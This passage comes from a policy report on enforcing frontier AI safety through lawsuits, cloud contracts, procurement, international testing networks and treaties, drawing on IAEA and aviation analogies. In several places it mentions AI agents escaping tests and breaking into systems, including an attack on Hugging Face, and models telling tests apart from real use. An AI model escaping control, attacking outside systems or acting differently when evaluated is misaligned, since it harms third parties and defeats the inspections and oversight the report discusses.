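A victim can sue without waiting for a regulator, and can use the court to obtain internal documents that the developer would never publish. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Megan Garcia brought a similar case in Florida against Character Technologies, whose chatbot her son had used before his death. A federal judge let most of her case go ahead in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

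Private claims can also cost a developer far more than penalties under a state safety law. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, 1,500 times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53. But the authors had a clear legal claim and could point to particular books. A developer that skips a test for biological weapons may harm nobody for years, and a lawsuit filed after a disaster would come too late to prevent it.

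Damages are easier to collect across borders than fines. California's statute on foreign judgments lets the state's courts enforce awards of money but excludes fines and other penalties. If a Brazilian court ordered Heron's developer to pay a hospital $10 million in compensation, the hospital could ask a Californian court to collect it, provided the Brazilian court had proper jurisdiction and the trial was fair. A Brazilian regulator couldn't use that statute to collect a $10 million fine. A country that wants to hold foreign developers to account may therefore achieve more by giving its citizens a right to compensation than by raising its fines.

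Foreign victims may have more trouble suing in the United States. After the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, the Indian government and many victims sued the company in American courts. In 1986 a judge in New York sent the cases to India, finding its courts more suitable. Union Carbide settled in 1989 for $470 million, though India had sought $3.3 billion. An American judge could similarly tell a Brazilian hospital to sue at home first.

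Even a victim with a strong case can't recover more than a developer has. In the example above, the $100 million safeguard would reduce the expected loss of a developer with $50 billion in assets by only $25 million a year, so the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't persuade the developer to buy it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts address this by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases where a much larger disaster could easily have happened. A jury in a case about a minor break-in by an escaped agent could then charge the developer for the risk it had taken as well as the damage done. This would make lawsuits much more useful for frontier safety, but courts or legislators would have to adopt it first.

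### Cutting off a developer by contract

A cloud provider can switch off a customer's servers without going to court. In September 2025, without an order from a regulator, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by an Israeli military unit. It did so only after The Guardian revealed that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and the unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere before Microsoft acted.

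Ansari reviews a proposal by Heim and colleagues to give cloud providers a formal role in keeping records, verifying what developers do and enforcing the rules. This should be easiest for large training runs, because a provider knows which customer has rented 10,000 chips for three months. It is much harder once customers are using a model, because a provider would have to examine huge numbers of small requests, many of them private.

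Cloud providers also have financial reasons to protect the biggest developers. Amazon, for example, is a major investor in Anthropic, so cutting the company off would reduce both Amazon's cloud revenue and the value of its investment. Cases of a cloud provider ending a frontier developer's contract over a safety breach are hard to find. Providers can drop small developers more easily, but those developers are less likely to have the most dangerous models.

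Investors can influence an AI developer, though not necessarily in favour of caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it, Microsoft offered to hire him and investors pressed for his return. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. This suggests that investors may resist a decision that threatens their money even if the directors have the legal right to make it, although the dispute wasn't simply about safety.

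Large customers can set conditions before they buy. On 30 March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two departments to recommend new certifications for companies that want to sell AI to California, according to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026). A developer that refused to explain its policies could lose state contracts. Private companies could set similar conditions, but a hospital that buys an AI system can rarely check whether the developer has told the truth.

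Governments may also use contracts for reasons that have little to do with safety, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Under California's March order, the state will make its own assessment of any company that the federal government labels a supply chain risk and may keep buying from it, according to The American Bazaar. If one large customer rejects a developer but another will still buy from it, the developer has less reason to give in.

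### How far could private enforcement go?

Private enforcers can already do some things that Congress and most foreign governments can't. An auditor can hire engineers at market salaries, an insurer can change its terms within months, and a global bank can put the same safety clause into its contracts in 40 countries. If a large developer needed a clean audit to get insurance, and insurance to get customers, it might test its models carefully even where no official could require it to. A small country would benefit from those tests without setting up its own inspectorate.

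Most of these enforcers depend on the company they are meant to restrain. The company pays the auditor or gives it access, buys the insurer's policies and rents the cloud provider's chips. A strict auditor may lose work to a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage bonds. Many of the top-rated bonds later collapsed.

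Supporters can reply that the rules can remove much of the conflict. A state could assign auditors, as California's experts suggest, require developers to buy insurance, and punish auditors that hide bad results. This is a good reply, but each of these measures relies on a state. Such a system could spare a state from employing hundreds of testers, though someone would still need the power to force developers to let the testers in.

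### Talks, treaties and testing networks

The oldest international efforts on frontier AI mainly produce information. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on its latest edition. It summarises the evidence but makes no policy recommendations. Governments can use its findings to decide which tests to demand, but Bengio and colleagues can't inspect developers.

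National testing bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which they launched under another name in 2024. It runs joint tests and compares methods, which should make one country's results more useful in another. The network can't compel a developer to submit a model, and few of its members can do so in their own countries. China isn't a member, though testers can examine Chinese developers' open-weight models.

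The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty, called the Framework Convention, requires countries to assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But each country can choose whether to apply its rules directly to private companies or deal with those companies in some other way, and activities that protect national security are exempt. Countries report to a conference of the treaty's members, which has no inspectors and can't fine a developer.

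The convention's membership may also limit its influence. Schwab and colleagues note that five of the eleven non-member states that negotiated the treaty were Latin American and the rest were rich countries. None came from Africa, South or Southeast Asia, or the East Asian mainland. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee responsible for AI as observers in 2025, after it had finished the text.

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced on 25 September 2026 that the United States and China would have a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company, US officials could use the channel to explain that it had escaped from a test and wasn't an attack. This could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it wouldn't give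 Chinese inspectors access to OpenAI or American inspectors access to Moonshot. Each government would have to rely on what the other chose to tell it, and even the developer might not know about an incident right away. In July, OpenAI didn't know for days that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

### Would nuclear-style inspections work?

OpenAI's leaders said in 2023 that the most powerful AI systems might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons don't turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. Each country declares what material it has and where, and inspectors check its records by counting items, weighing containers and taking samples. They seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They wipe surfaces with cloths and analyse the dust, since tiny particles can reveal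 enrichment that a government hasn't declared. Countries that accept an Additional Protocol give inspectors wider access, sometimes at very short notice.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors can't punish anyone. If the agency's 35-member Board of Governors decides that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the country to the UN Security Council. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. This process may not stop a country that is willing to accept the consequences. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, withdrew from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

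An AI inspectorate would have a harder job at both stages. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and a bomb needs several kilograms of it, but someone can copy a model's weights without removing anything from the building. Inspectors could count chips and examine training records, but they would also need to test the model. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests may miss a dangerous ability. Chips that report their location could help inspectors count them but wouldn't reveal what a model can do.

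Punishment would be harder still, because the two main home states, the United States and China, can both veto Security Council sanctions. If an inspectorate reported that an American laboratory had ignored a dangerous test result, the United States could veto any sanctions over it.

Aviation avoids this problem by letting each country act on the findings of international audits. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well governments supervise their airlines. In 2015 it publicly flagged a significant safety concern about Thailand, and later that year the US aviation authority downgraded the country's rating, which barred Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. ICAO didn't need to impose fines because a foreign regulator could restrict the airlines' access to a market they wanted.

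*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system. An international body would certify countries whose AI regulation met its standards, and members would refuse to import products that used AI from countries that failed. As with Thailand, the threat would be losing a market. Thailand had far more to lose than its customers did, but a country that refused all American AI would lose most of the best models.

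### Which rules need to be international?

International agreements take years to negotiate, so it makes sense to concentrate on the issues where countries can do least by themselves. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas on four factors that give countries a reason to cooperate:

- Cross-border harm: a careless test in California can damage a hospital in Brazil.
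- Regulatory arbitrage: a developer can move an activity to a country with weaker rules.
- Uneven capacity: Kenya may lack the experts and chips to test a frontier model by itself.
- Incompatible standards: a developer may have to prepare different evidence for each regulator.

According to the paper, international rules have strong benefits for model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management, oversight of cloud providers, and labels that show where content came from. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, the origins of training data, bias, and chip distribution.

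Chips' place in the second group is surprising, since they face the firmest cross-border enforcement so far. The reason may be that a country that controls the supply can restrict exports without a treaty. The framework measures the benefits of cooperation, so a high score doesn't mean that countries are likely to agree.

Incompatible standards complicate incident reporting. Schwab and colleagues cite work by Gomez and others which finds that California's categories of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct equivalents in the EU's AI Act. A developer could therefore have to report an escaped agent in the EU but not in California, or the reverse. A shared definition would let officials compare cases even if each jurisdiction kept its own penalties.

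Negotiators would still have to choose the definition carefully. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives the example of a 1967 treaty that banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union designed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, which the treaty didn't forbid. Moscow agreed to a better-worded ban in 1979. A treaty based on a training-compute threshold could have a similar loophole if it didn't cover inference.

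Ansari, writing in September 2026, sorts twenty mechanisms that governments could use on models already in use into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how ready each one is. For fifteen of them, some commercial technology already exists at a major provider. But he finds none that would work adequately against a highly capable state running a model, and fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model. The ratings involve a lot of judgement. A second person checked seven of them, agreed on five and differed by one point out of four on the other two.

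Ansari also considers who could use these mechanisms. International agreements can create shared certification bodies and get countries to recognise each other's results, which no country can do alone. A national regulator can more easily order a company to cut off a user or withdraw a service, because it can rely on courts and police. The obvious division is for international bodies to verify and national ones to enforce. This would suit Kenya, which could rely on a shared test of Heron and use its own law to keep the model out of its hospitals.

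The case for giving international bodies a larger role is strongest where a developer's home state won't act. The US government has mostly left safety testing to voluntary agreements, although people in countries such as Australia and Brazil bear some of the risk. A joint inspectorate could spare developers from repeating the same dangerous-capability test for twenty governments, and give small countries access to experts they could not afford alone.

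Sceptics think the countries that matter most won't accept global coordination. Schwab and colleagues report that researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, argue that effective coordination can't happen while companies hold the data on what their models can do, rival powers refuse binding commitments and institutions can't enforce them. The Chatham House researchers expect it to become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where countries can build on existing institutions.

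Hodes, in an account that Schwab and colleagues also review, suggests that countries could begin with shared assessments and common standards, which customers and investors might come to expect. A developer without an accepted test result would then lose business in many countries, even without treaty penalties. This approach seems achievable for tests that developers are already willing to take. It is much less likely to make a developer delay a profitable model, or to persuade the US or Chinese government to let foreign inspectors read its leading laboratories' files.
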